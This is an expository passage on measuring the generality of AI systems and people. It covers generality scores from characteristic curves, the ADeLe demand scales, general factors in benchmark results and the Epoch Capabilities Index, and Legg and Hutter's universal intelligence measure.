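Hernández-Orallo and colleagues gave 496 people 23 mazes. Each maze is a lattice with yellow dots, and the solver has to find the route that collects the most dots. The mean γ was 0.31. About 13% of the participants scored below zero because they failed more often on the easier mazes, perhaps because they relied on a strategy that suits only some layouts. The correlation between capability and γ was 0.03, so people's skill at mazes was almost unrelated to how general that skill was.

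A second experiment compared 48 people with 12 computer programs on 35 letter series, where the task was to continue a sequence or fill a gap in it. The researchers rated difficulty using a measure by Leonid Levin that reflects how long a program must be, and how long it must run, to produce the series. The people had a mean γ of 0.45. Two programs based on arithmetic progressions reached high capabilities, between 11 and 12, but were less general than most people. They solved some hard series that advance by regular steps and failed easy ones that follow other patterns. MagicHaskeller, a program that infers rules from examples and was not made for letter series, was near the middle of the human range in both capability and generality. The sample of programs was small, but the generality measure separated the purpose-built programs from the general-purpose one.

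People who were better at solving letter series tended to be more general, with a correlation of 0.36. This is evidence against a version of the psychologist Charles Spearman's hypothesis that general intelligence shows less strongly in more able groups.

The evidence from other experiments is weaker. Across humans, macaques and six neural networks tested on recognising distorted images, capability and γ had a correlation of 0.92. But the images covered only a narrow range of difficulty, and Hernández-Orallo and colleagues warn that this alone might produce the correlation. In another test, ten rats had to tell a new smell from old ones, with up to 72 smells to remember. Most of the rats had nearly flat curves and therefore low generality. Either their memories were patchy, or the number of smells is a poor measure of how hard the task is for a rat. γ depends on both the animal and the difficulty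 scale, so it cannot show which explanation is right.

### How the difficulty scale changes the result

The main objection to the measure is that it depends on the difficulty scale. Hernández-Orallo concedes that the area under the curve changes even when a tester keeps the tasks in the same order and stretches the scale, for example by switching to logarithms.

Suppose a tester squares every difficulty in the table above and divides it by 10, so that the scale still runs from 0 to 10 but difficulty 5 becomes 2.5. Agent A's capability falls to 2.5 while Agent B's stays at 5, so the two agents are no longer equally capable. Their γ values stay at 1 and 0, because rescaling doesn't change the shape of Agent A's sharp drop or Agent B's flat curve. The frontier model's curve has neither shape, and its γ falls from 0.57 to 0.28.

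γ also depends on where the scale ends. If the tester extends the original scale to 20 and Agent B solves nothing above 10, its capability and spread stay at 5, but its γ rises from 0 to 0.67, even though it still fails in the same half of the domains. The mean γ of 0.45 for letter series and 0.31 for mazes does not show that people are more general at letter series, because the two scales may not end at comparable points.

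Changing the order of the tasks by difficulty affects the results more than stretching the scale does. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues examined 419 programs that sort 150 iris flowers into three species. They compared two difficulty scales using the same answers from the programs. On the first scale, a flower is hard to classify if many of the ten flowers most similar to it belong to other species. On the second, it is hard if a decision tree has to check many conditions to classify it. The most capable program is a neural network on the first scale and a linear discriminant on the second. The most general is a type of decision tree on the first scale and a support vector machine, another standard method, on the second.

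A tester can measure a task's difficulty by a property of the task itself, such as the size of a maze, or by how well other test-takers do on it. The first kind of measure, which is intrinsic to the task, lets the tester assess a single system on its own, and the result stays the same when new systems appear. But it usually works only within one task family, since nobody knows how large a maze must be to be as hard as remembering 20 smells.

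A scale built on other test-takers' results can cover any mixture of tasks, but it changes with the population. If ten people all solve a simple sum and only two of them solve a hard integral, the integral ranks as the harder task. Adding 30 copies of a program that can do the integral but not the sum reverses the ranking. The failure rate is now 75% for the sum and 20% for the integral, and the people's results look unusual. This is a real danger when the population consists of AI systems, because anyone can copy software.

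Human results are more stable, but people and machines may find different tasks hard. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* notes that language models may solve college-level mathematics problems and still struggle with basic arithmetic. Such a model looks specialised on a human scale. That is the right result for a manager who wants to hand over any job that a competent person would find easy, but an engineer might get better predictions from a scale fitted to the machine. Human and machine difficulty are at least related. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) points to tests on tasks such as addition and anagrams, where success falls along a regular S-shaped curve as difficulty rises.

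Like any measure of generality, γ also depends on which tasks the tester includes. If the tester uses only chess puzzles, a strong engine will solve every puzzle up to a very high difficulty and have a γ near 1.

### Annotated demand levels

To compare systems across many kinds of task, testers need difficulty scales that apply to all of those tasks. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, which appeared as a preprint in 2025 and in *Nature* in April 2026, provides 18 such scales for questions in text. The project is called ADeLe, short for annotated demand levels.

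Eleven of the scales cover general abilities, such as logical reasoning, attention and understanding other minds. Five cover areas of knowledge, such as natural science. The last two cover how unusual a question is and how much time it takes, both of which can make a question harder without requiring more skill. For example, getting ten easy additions all right is harder than getting one right, although the arithmetic is no more advanced. The researchers also record how easily someone could guess the answer.

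Each scale has a rubric that describes every level from 0 (no demand) to 5+ and gives three sample questions for each. In one puzzle, Sally leaves a marble in a basket, Anne moves it while Sally is away, and the solver has to say where Sally will look for it. The puzzle might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. As a rule of thumb, one person in 10^(l−1) should be able to answer a question at level l, or one in 100 at level 3 and one in 10,000 at level 5.

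The researchers used the language model GPT-4o to apply the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 existing benchmarks. To check the ratings, five people rated a sample of 900 questions. Their average agreement with each other was 0.83 on an index where 0.7 counts as good, and GPT-4o's agreement with their eventual consensus was 0.86. All five were among the paper's authors, so outsiders might agree less.

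The researchers then run a model on the questions and draw a characteristic curve for each scale. Hard questions usually make several demands at once, so at each level of a scale they keep only the questions in which no other demand exceeds that level. They fit an S-shaped curve to the success rates and take the model's ability to be the level at which it succeeds half the time.

For knowledge of natural science, this procedure left 3,785 questions and gave Meta's Llama-3.1-405B an ability of 4.3. The model's average score on those questions was 62%. According to the preprint's calculations, if a tester repeated the level-5 questions 500 times, the average would fall below 40% because it depends on the mixture of questions. The ability would still be 4.3, since it depends on the difficulty at which the model starts to fail.

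ADeLe produces a profile of 18 abilities. It keeps the characteristic curve from the 2021 work but summarises each curve by ability alone, so it gives no single figure for generality. Readers have to judge generality from how even the profile is and how steep the curves are. The curves for attention are steep, which means a model's success depends largely on the level of demand. The curves for social science are much flatter, perhaps because success there depends on whether a model happens to know a particular fact.

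Such profiles can explain seemingly contradictory results. A 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model scored 90.5% on one benchmark of mathematical reasoning and 13.3% on another. Its reasoning abilities were between 4.2 and 4.5. Typical questions in the first benchmark require level 2 or lower, while those in the second require around 4 and sometimes 5. The benchmarks' own profiles show that none of the 20 both covered a good range of levels in the abilities it was supposed to test and kept other demands low. MedCalcBench is supposed to test medical calculation but mainly tests whether a model can find the relevant details in a patient's record.

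### Predicting results on new tasks

If demand levels capture what makes questions hard, they should help predict success on questions a model has not yet attempted. For each of 15 models, the researchers trained a simple statistical predictor on the demand ratings and compared it with two predictors that used the question's wording, one a fine-tuned language model and the other based on a numerical summary of the words. The table gives the probability that a predictor assigns a higher chance of success to a randomly chosen question the model answered correctly than to a randomly chosen one it got wrong. Random guessing would score 0.5.

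| Predictor | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand levels | 0.839 | 0.810 | 0.747 |
| Fine-tuned language model | 0.840 | 0.788 | 0.692 |
| Summary of the words | 0.805 | 0.740 | 0.480 |

The demand levels do no better than the fine-tuned model on familiar tasks, but they do better on new tasks, and their advantage grows on entirely new benchmarks. This is the best evidence that the scales measure something general, because a predictor that had only learned the quirks of particular benchmarks would fail on others, as the one based on a summary of the words does. Even so, 0.747 is far from certainty, and the drop is largest for models that reason step by step before answering. For OpenAI's o1, the drop is from 0.853 on familiar tasks to 0.710 on new benchmarks.

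The battery has become too easy for the strongest models. o1, from December 2024, answered 84% of the questions correctly, and few questions reach level 5 or higher. To complete the curves, the researchers assume that every model's success rate falls to zero at level 20, and they give this assumption half the weight in the fit. An ability score above 5 therefore depends a lot on this assumption. The researchers propose a second set of rubrics for levels 5 to 10.

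The questions are also unevenly distributed. About a third come from the exam-style benchmark MMLU-Pro and only 34 from a spatial reasoning task, according to the project's website, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *ADeLe v1.0*. Every question is in text, so a protein-structure predictor or a speech transcription model would score zero on all 18 scales, as would a system that could do nothing. ADeLe can show how evenly a language model's abilities are spread, but it cannot yet identify what a narrow system of another kind is good at.

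### Work with ability profiles in 2026

Comparing abilities within a profile makes sense only if a level means the same on every scale. Romero and colleagues tested this with human results from school assessments and reasoning tests. ADeLe's rule of thumb implies that each step up a scale divides the share of people who succeed by ten, but they found that a step divides it by about 32 for volume, 17 for attention and 5 for knowledge, and hardly changes it for comprehension. Two steps would therefore divide it by about a thousand for volume and 26 for knowledge. A model that scores 4 on every scale has an uneven profile compared with people, which matters if a law sets the same threshold on every scale.

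These corrections are uncertain. Nobody has tested a representative sample of the world's population, so Romero and colleagues asked language models to estimate how everyone would do from the results of particular groups. They checked the method by predicting a test's full results from those of a subgroup. On one set of reasoning tests, the estimates were off by 3 to 4 percentage points on average, which was closer than the subgroup's unadjusted results. On TIMSS, an international test of school mathematics and science, the errors were 12 to 16 points, and the estimates correlated less strongly with the true results (about 0.5 to 0.7) than the subgroup's unadjusted results did (0.83). The scales probably do differ, given how large the estimated differences are, but the exact factors are uncertain.

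Others have adapted the approach. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* extends it from capabilities to propensities, meaning how a system tends to behave. In *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) wrote their own rubrics and profiled six models from Google and OpenAI on 19,535 questions. They merged abilities that questions tend to demand together, which left eight dimensions. All six models had similar profiles, strong in factual knowledge, language and social understanding but weak in reasoning about objects and how to use them. Ability varied much more across dimensions than across models. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest of the six, stood out mainly in planning and in combining information.

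Prunty and colleagues also tested their method on 20 simulated systems whose true abilities they knew. When they analysed each system separately, they recovered the shape of its profile well (a correlation of 0.92 between true and estimated values) but learned almost nothing about its overall level (0.12). Their statistical model includes a constant for how easy the questions are in general, and a strong system on hard questions produces the same results as a weak system on easy ones. Using one constant for all 20 systems raised the correlation for overall level to 0.98. In this model, a tester can therefore find a system's relative strengths from its results alone, but needs a shared reference point to measure its overall level.

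To connect the profiles to jobs, Prunty and colleagues asked 410 employees which abilities mattered most for their main activities and used the answers to weight each model's abilities. The weights reflect how important each ability is, not how much of it the work requires, so the score can rank models for a trial but cannot show that any of them would succeed.

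## The general factor in scores across many models

In 1904 Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests seem to have little in common. Psychologists call this pattern the positive manifold. Spearman attributed it to a single hidden variable, general intelligence or g, that helps with every test. More broadly, a general factor is a hidden variable that accounts for much of the variation in scores among a group of test-takers. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, reports that g typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation in people's scores, and that the pattern holds across many cultures and sets of tests.

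Researchers have applied the same methods to AI by treating language models as the test-takers and benchmarks as the tests. They usually find a general factor at least as strong as the one in people. Such a factor alone does not show that the models are general.

### From a table of scores to a hidden ability

Suppose four language models take three tests and get these percentage scores.

| Model | Mathematics | Coding | Law |
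|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25 | 35 | 15 |
| B | 45 | 25 | 50 |
| C | 45 | 65 | 70 |
| D | 85 | 75 | 65 |

The correlation between mathematics and coding is 0.72, between mathematics and law 0.69, and between coding and law 0.68. All three are positive, so they form a small positive manifold, although the models rank in a different order on each test.

Principal component analysis summarises such a table with as few numbers as possible. It first puts the tests on a common scale by subtracting each test's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. It then finds the weighted sum of test scores that varies most across the models, called the first principal component. Here the weights are almost equal (0.58, 0.58 and 0.57), and the four models score −2.0, −0.8, 0.8 and 2.0. This one number per model accounts for 80% of the variation. Further components account for the rest, such as model B doing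 better at law than at coding. If the three tests had been uncorrelated, each component would have accounted for a third.

Factor analysis assumes that each standardised score is a hidden factor multiplied by a number called the test's loading, plus a part specific to that test. If one factor is the only link between the tests, the correlation between any two of them equals the product of their loadings. Loadings of 0.861 for mathematics, 0.840 for coding and 0.805 for law reproduce the three correlations above. A squared loading is the share of a test's variation that the factor explains, and the average here is 70%. The first component explains 80% of the variation in the same table because it also absorbs some variation specific to single tests, so published percentages from the two methods are not directly comparable.

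Item response theory usually works with individual questions. In a common version, the chance that a test-taker with ability θ answers a question of difficulty b correctly is:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

The number a sets how sharply success depends on ability. When ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is 50%. With a = 1 and ability one unit above difficulty, it is 73%. The curve has the same S-shape as many agent characteristic curves, but here the statistician estimates abilities and difficulties together from the pattern of right and wrong answers. The statistician can therefore place test-takers who answered different questions on one scale, provided enough of the questions overlap.

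None of these methods can show that the hidden factor is a real thing inside the test-takers. Krakauer distinguishes "psychometric g", a regularity in the scores, from "psychological g", a single capacity that causes it. In 1916 the psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed how psychometric g could exist without psychological g. Suppose there are 100 small, independent skills, and each test draws on 60 of them at random. Two tests will then share about 36 skills, and their scores will correlate at about 36/60, or 0.6, even though no single ability causes the correlation. Others have proposed that separate abilities help each other develop, which would also make them correlate.

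### What analyses of language models have found

Early studies disagreed about the number of factors. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), Burnell and colleagues found three in 2023: reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. Comprehension explained the largest part of the shared variation, 33%, and correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of a model's size. In 2024 Ilić and Gignac found one factor common to all the benchmarks, with an average loading of 0.81, which explained 66% of the variation. They also found a narrower factor for reading, writing and specialist knowledge. Their sample of 591 models and 12 benchmarks was much larger than most. Krakauer notes that they preferred to speak of general "achievement" because the scores resembled acquired knowledge and gave little sign of on-the-spot reasoning.

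The *ADELE technical blog* treats this conflict as a sign that the sets of tests did not cover enough of what intelligence includes. The two results also conflict less than they seem to, because Burnell and colleagues' comprehension factor correlated at 0.43 and 0.51 with the other two. Those correlations are consistent with a broader factor above all three, as in the hierarchy psychologists use to describe human abilities.

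*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (March 2026) covers 156 models and ten widely used benchmarks. It reports that a single factor accounts for 75% of the variation in scores and that every benchmark has a loading above 0.76 on that factor. It concludes that many benchmarks measure much the same thing and that the field needs tests of more distinct abilities.

Krakauer found that the first component accounted for 90% of the variation in scores, the highest figure reported. He collected scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025, and 19 of them had results on all five of his main benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, school mathematics, competition mathematics, coding and graduate-level science.

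Much of that could reflect progress over time. Recent models are better than early ones at nearly everything, so any two benchmarks will correlate across six years of releases, even if developers had to work on each skill separately. Krakauer therefore fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores by release date and analysed how far each model fell above or below it. The first component still accounted for 77%, and all ten correlations between benchmarks stayed positive. A model that is good at mathematics for its date tends to be good at coding for its date too. This correction does not remove another common cause, since two models released in the same month can differ greatly in size and in the amount of data they were trained on.

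Krakauer also looked for structure beneath the general factor by removing the first component and correlating what remained. Seven of the ten correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24, which he takes as evidence of competing groups of abilities. The average is weak evidence for this. When five tests have nearly equal weights, the remainders for each model must add up to about zero, so their correlations will average about −1/4 whatever the models are like. The individual pairs are more informative. Competition mathematics and graduate-level science stayed positively correlated (0.59), as did school mathematics and coding (0.53), while school mathematics and graduate-level science had a strong negative correlation (−0.80). With only 19 models, these groupings are tentative.

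### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has turned the general factor into a continuously updated league table. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method, which resembles item response theory but uses whole benchmarks in place of questions:

score = σ(α(C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is the benchmark's slope, and σ is the S-shaped function in the formula for P above. A computer searches for the values that best reproduce all known scores. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They estimated a capability of 1.60 for GPT-4 and 2.65 for GPT-5. On a benchmark with difficulty 1.60 and slope 2, the formula predicts a score of 50% for GPT-4 and 89% for GPT-5.

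The public index rescales these values so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch AI compares it to an IQ test, since both are meant to measure a broad ability that helps with many tasks. The index can compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark. This is useful because individual benchmarks quickly become too easy, and a benchmark on which every recent model scores 95% cannot rank them.

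Ho and colleagues say that one number cannot capture everything a model can do, and that they chose it for simplicity. They tested its usefulness by comparing it with "time horizons", a measure of how long people need for the software tasks that a model can complete. The index explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with a median of 62% for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data. It also made some consistent errors, such as underestimating several Claude models on a software engineering benchmark and overestimating them on one that uses images. Google's Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern.

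Epoch AI's *benchmark scores are well correlated* compares 15 benchmarks in pairs, measuring how similarly each pair ranks the models tested on both. The median rank correlation is 0.79 for benchmarks in the same field and 0.68 for benchmarks in different fields. Subject matter therefore makes little difference, although Epoch AI warns that benchmarks with results spread over many years will have inflated correlations.

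In late 2025, Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examined what the index leaves out, applying principal component analysis to benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. The first component had positive weights on its main benchmarks and accounted for about half the variation in scores, much less than in Krakauer's smaller table. The second component was barely stronger than random data would produce, but it was interpretable. Models scored high on it if they were good at operating computers and carrying out long tasks, and weak at vision and very hard mathematics. It was named "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models were all Claude models, while the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

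Epoch AI now publishes separate indices for fields such as mathematics and software engineering. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra leads Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall. Astra scores a record 170 on the mathematics index but trails Fable 5.1 by 164 to 167 on software engineering, so the overall score would mislead a company choosing a model to write code.

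### A proposal for the EU's AI Act

Regulators could use the same statistics to decide which models need the strictest oversight. The AI Act puts extra duties on general-purpose models with "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) suggests how to identify these models. It is an outside study for the European Commission's research service.

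Under the proposal by Hobbhahn and colleagues, an expert group would first choose a varied set of benchmarks, then weight each one using principal component analysis of existing models' results. A model would count as having high-impact capabilities if its weighted score reached that of a reference model. Hobbhahn and colleagues use GPT-4o as the reference and work through an example with four benchmarks and more than 30 models. To save effort, evaluators would not need to run the full set on a model that did badly on individual benchmarks. The proposal also recommends revising the benchmarks, threshold and reference model every six months, and guarding against developers who deliberately make a model underperform.

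The proposal relies partly on work by Ruan and colleagues (2024), who found that three components explained 97% of the variation in language models' benchmark results. These components were related to general knowledge, reasoning and programming, and rose steadily with the logarithm of the compute used in training. Hobbhahn and colleagues see this as a reason to believe that a few hidden capabilities exist more or less independently of the benchmarks chosen. They caution that the available models and benchmarks change quickly, and that nobody has fully shown what the components mean.

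The approach is reasonable for its intended purpose, which is to rank models that an authority has already classified as general-purpose. A weighted score from several benchmarks is also harder to distort than a single result. But the approach cannot determine whether a model is general-purpose in the first place. A model that was outstanding at designing viruses and poor at everything else would fall below the threshold, however dangerous it was.

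### Whether one strong factor makes the models general

A general factor depends on differences between test-takers and is unaffected by how well they do as a group. Suppose the law test in the table of four models were so much harder that every score on it fell to a tenth of its value, with the best model getting 7%. None of the models could do legal work, but the correlations would be the same and the first component would still account for 80% of the variation. A population of identical models that could do everything would show no general factor, because their scores would not vary.

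Hernández-Orallo (2019), in *AI Generality and Spearman's Law of Diminishing Returns*, points out that the positive manifold is a property of the tests and the population together. A single model's score on the first component, like an average, can hide very uneven performance across the tests.

Whether the factor appears can also depend on which systems are tested. Suppose we add a chess engine and a protein-structure predictor to the four language models, along with a chess test and a protein test. The language models score 10, 20, 20 and 30 on each new test. Each specialist scores 100 on its own test and zero on everything else. The table gives the share of variation that the first component explains.

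| Test-takers | Mathematics, coding and law | The same three plus chess and proteins |
|---|---|---|
| Four language models | 80% | 85% |
| Four language models, chess engine and protein predictor | 93% | 59% |

When the tester uses all five tests, adding the two specialists lowers the correlation between mathematics and chess from 0.97 to −0.24. But if the tester uses only mathematics, coding and law, adding them makes the general factor stronger, because they fail all three tests and look like very weak language models. A high percentage therefore does not show that a population contains no narrow systems. Epoch AI acknowledges the same limitation in its index, where a highly specialised model may get a low score despite being very capable in its own field.

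A defender of the general factor can reply that chess engines do not belong in the population. Psychologists do not include pocket calculators when they study human intelligence, and a factor found among language models is meant to describe language models. This is fair, and it makes the factor useful for prediction. A new language model that does well on five benchmarks will probably do well on a sixth, which helps a tester with little time. But this prediction assumes that the new model resembles the others. A tester checking whether an unfamiliar system is narrow cannot assume this, because its developer may have trained it for only one field.

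Another reply is that size and training data do cause the correlations, but this doesn't make them misleading. If more data and computing improve a model at everything, then they are how the model becomes general. Whether they do is partly an open question. Epoch AI describes two possibilities that produce nearly the same benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs success on seemingly unrelated tasks, so improving it improves everything. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and rise together only because customers want all of them and developers pay to improve each one.

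Claudiness is slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on coding and on long tasks with tools, and its models did not also become exceptional at advanced mathematics. Epoch AI considers developers' heavy spending on specialised training data to be better evidence, though even that would be consistent with training that carries over well between fields. A direct test would check whether scores on an unusual benchmark that nobody had trained for followed the general ranking. But outsiders do not know what the models were trained on, so they cannot tell which tasks are unusual.

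In the deep world, a model that is very strong in one demanding field would probably be strong in other fields too, whatever its developer intended. In the contingent world, a developer could build a strong specialist simply by not paying to develop other abilities.

Performance on realistic work gives another check on the index. In October 2026 Epoch AI graded leading models on tasks its own staff do, such as designing charts and planning research. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain in *We tried to automate Epoch* that a model's score is the share of the standards for human employees that its output meets, and that only 100% would justify handing over the task. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65%, consistent with their nearly equal places on the index.

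Their successors, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, were roughly tied at the top of the index in November, but Astra averaged 65% on the work tasks, 17 points below Fable. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that neither met the employee standard. These tasks come from a single employer, and other work can favour Astra. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked Astra first on 206 professional tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, law and biology, but found it weak at software engineering.

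Such differences are compatible with a strong general factor. The factor mostly separates weak models from strong ones. When two models have almost the same overall level, their particular strengths determine which does better on a given task.

### Whether the factor weakens among the most able

Spearman hypothesized that scores on different tests correlate less strongly in more able groups, a pattern psychologists call Spearman's law of diminishing returns. When he split a group of people by ability, he found an average correlation between tests of 0.78 in the low-ability group but only 0.47 in the group of normal ability. One explanation is that a weakness in some central process limits a person's performance on every test, while people without that weakness can differ in their specific skills.

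The law is disputed, as Hernández-Orallo recounts. The psychologist Arthur Jensen pointed out that able groups often vary less in overall ability, which by itself lowers correlations. Suppose the score on each of two tests is the sum of general ability, with a variance of 4, and a skill specific to that test, with a variance of 1. The correlation between the scores is 4/(4 + 1), or 0.8. In a group where the standard deviation of general ability is half as large, its variance is 1 and the correlation is 1/(1 + 1), or 0.5, although the tests depend on general ability as before.

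Difficulty may also matter. Able people can solve easy questions by routine, so an easy test may hardly draw on their general intelligence. In 1995 Fogarty and Stankov gave harder problems to the more able group and easier ones to the less able group. The effect reversed, with the more able group having the higher correlations.

Hernández-Orallo looked for the law in two populations of artificial agents: programs entered in a 2015 competition to play many different video games, and very simple programs acting in small artificial worlds, each governed by its own fixed rule. He compared the average correlation between tasks in groups of agents of different ability and did not find the law in either population. He had thought correlations might instead grow as AI systems became more capable and more general, but the results did not clearly support that either.

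Krakauer's figures for language models look more like Spearman's. On four benchmarks, the first component accounted for 92% of the variation among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, 80% among seven released over the next six months, and 64% among four released after that. Krakauer links the decline to the arrival of models that reason step by step, which improve more on some tests than on others.

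The last figure rests on too few models to support this. Four test-takers can produce at most three components, so the first had to be at least 33%, and it would often be well above that even if the scores were random. Strong models also reach the top of easy benchmarks, which leaves little general variation to measure. Krakauer found a similar decline between the first two periods, from 92% to 77%, after adding the graduate-level science test, so easy benchmarks may not fully explain the decline. A better test would follow Fogarty and Stankov by giving each group of models questions that are equally hard for that group, with enough models in each group to compare correlations between groups.

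## Measures from algorithmic information theory

Breadth, generality and the general factor all depend on which tasks or test-takers someone chooses. Algorithmic information theory studies how short a computer program can be and still produce a given result. It offers a way to include every task a computer could set, and to weight each one by a mathematical rule instead of a tester's judgement. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) uses this theory to define a single number for the intelligence of any system. A high value requires success in a great many environments, so the number also measures generality.

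### The length of the shortest program

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of symbols, written K, is the length of the shortest program that prints the string and then stops. A million digits that repeat 01 over and over have a low complexity, because the 18-character Python program `print("01"*500000)` prints them. At eight bits per character, that program is 144 bits long. The shortest program for a million digits from coin tosses almost certainly has to contain more or less the whole string, so the complexity of those digits is about a million bits.

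Most strings are patternless because there are too few short programs to produce them. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ⁺¹ programs that are at least k bits shorter, so at most one string in 2ᵏ⁻¹ has a program that saves k bits. For example, at most one string in 524,288 has a program that saves 20 bits.

Complexity depends on the programming language or, formally, on the reference machine that runs the programs. Any two such machines have a translator between them, and its length limits the difference in complexity. If the translator is 500 bits long, switching machines raises a string's complexity by at most 500 bits. That hardly matters for a string whose complexity is a million bits, but it has a large effect on universal intelligence.

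### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter start by informally defining intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment can be anything that exchanges signals with an agent. At each step, the agent sends an action and receives an observation and a reward. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads. The action is the guess, the observation is how the coins landed, and the reward is a dollar for a correct guess. In chess, the action is a move and the reward comes with a win.

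The universal intelligence of an agent π is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

The sum covers every environment μ that a computer could simulate and that gives a total reward of at most 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent π can expect there, from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the environment's complexity in bits, and 2^(−K(μ)) is its weight. Each extra bit halves the weight, so a 5-bit environment has a weight of 1/32 and a 10-bit one has 1/1,024.

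The weights express Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Most people continue 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8, but its next value is 58. Intelligence tests count 10 as correct because the rule behind it is simpler, and Υ likewise gives higher scores to agents that expect simple rules.

Complexity in this sense differs from difficulty. An elaborate environment that pays the full reward whatever the agent does is complex but easy.

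### Why superhuman chess adds almost nothing

This example uses two toy games and chess against a fixed opponent. In the button game, one of two buttons always gives a reward and the other never does. In the switching game, the agent earns a reward whenever it presses a different button from last time. Suppose the shortest programs for the button game, the switching game and chess are 5, 7 and 1,000 bits long. The simple learner in the table remembers which button earned a reward after each previous press, and presses a random button a tenth of the time. Once it has learned either toy game, it is right 95% of the time.

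| Agent | Button game (weight 1/32) | Switching game (weight 1/128) | Chess (weight about 10⁻³⁰¹) | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random presser | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.020 |
| Simple learner | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.037 |
| Chess engine | 0 | 0 | 1 | about 10⁻³⁰¹ |

Legg and Hutter reach the same conclusion about Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, because chess carries a tiny weight and Deep Blue fails at everything else. If the engine in the table pressed buttons at random when not playing chess, it would tie with the random presser, because its mastery of chess would make no visible difference to its score.

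Complex environments still matter as a group, because each added bit of program length allows up to twice as many programs. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, generated 200,000 random environment programs and found that more than 60% were over ten symbols long. An agent therefore gains a lot by coping with complex environments in general and almost nothing by mastering one of them, as it should under a measure of generality.

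The formula also ranks simple agents sensibly. In another of Legg and Hutter's games, an agent can rest at the bottom of a playground slide for a small reward, or climb for no reward and then earn several times as much on the way down. An agent that considers only the next reward never climbs, so an agent that looks two steps ahead scores higher. AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer could run, scores highest. It weighs every computable environment consistent with its experience and picks the action with the highest expected reward.

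### Weights that nobody can compute

No program can calculate K for every string. To confirm that a program is the shortest, a tester would have to run all the shorter candidates, but some never stop, and no general method can tell which ones. A tester who finds a 300-bit program for an environment therefore knows only that the environment's complexity is at most 300 bits.

Legg and Hutter reply that a definition need not be a practical test. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no regularities, but check actual sequences for only a limited list of them. If they had defined randomness by the list, someone could have built a patterned sequence that passed every check and so counted as random. This is a good defence of the definition, but it leaves open whether any workable approximation ranks systems in the same order as the definition does.

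### How the reference machine changes the ranking

The choice of reference machine is a more serious problem. Adding one rule to the machine from the example reverses the ranking. If a program begins with 1, the new machine runs chess, and if the program begins with 0, the machine runs the rest of it as before. The new machine can still run everything the old one could, but chess now has a one-bit program and a weight of 1/2, while the programs for the button and switching games grow to 6 and 8 bits. The chess engine now scores 0.5 and the simple learner 0.019.

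Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove that this can happen to any ranking. For every agent that a computer could run, including one that does nothing, some reference machine brings its score arbitrarily close to the maximum. The proof uses an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent does what the favoured agent would do, and gives no further reward once it does anything else. A reference machine that gives this environment enough weight makes imitating the favoured agent almost the best policy. Likewise, an AIXI designed for one reference machine can score close to the minimum on another.

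In a simpler case, Leike and Hutter put 99.9% of the weight on an environment where the first action leads to full reward forever or to none. Every agent then scores above 0.999 or below 0.001, depending only on its first action.

Leike and Hutter acknowledge that their example machines are unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of "natural" that testers could use to exclude such machines. Markus Müller tried to identify the simplest machines by how easily machines can simulate one another, but the problem turned out to have no mathematical solution. Testers could instead require short translators to and from a standard machine, but they would then have to justify their choice of standard machine.

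It seems better to treat the reference machine like the list of tasks in a measure of breadth. If testers declare the machine in advance, they can compare systems fairly, and other people can repeat the comparison on a different machine. The score then measures breadth over an enormous list of tasks, with weights that depend on the chosen machine, so it is no longer universal.

### Whether simple environments resemble useful ones

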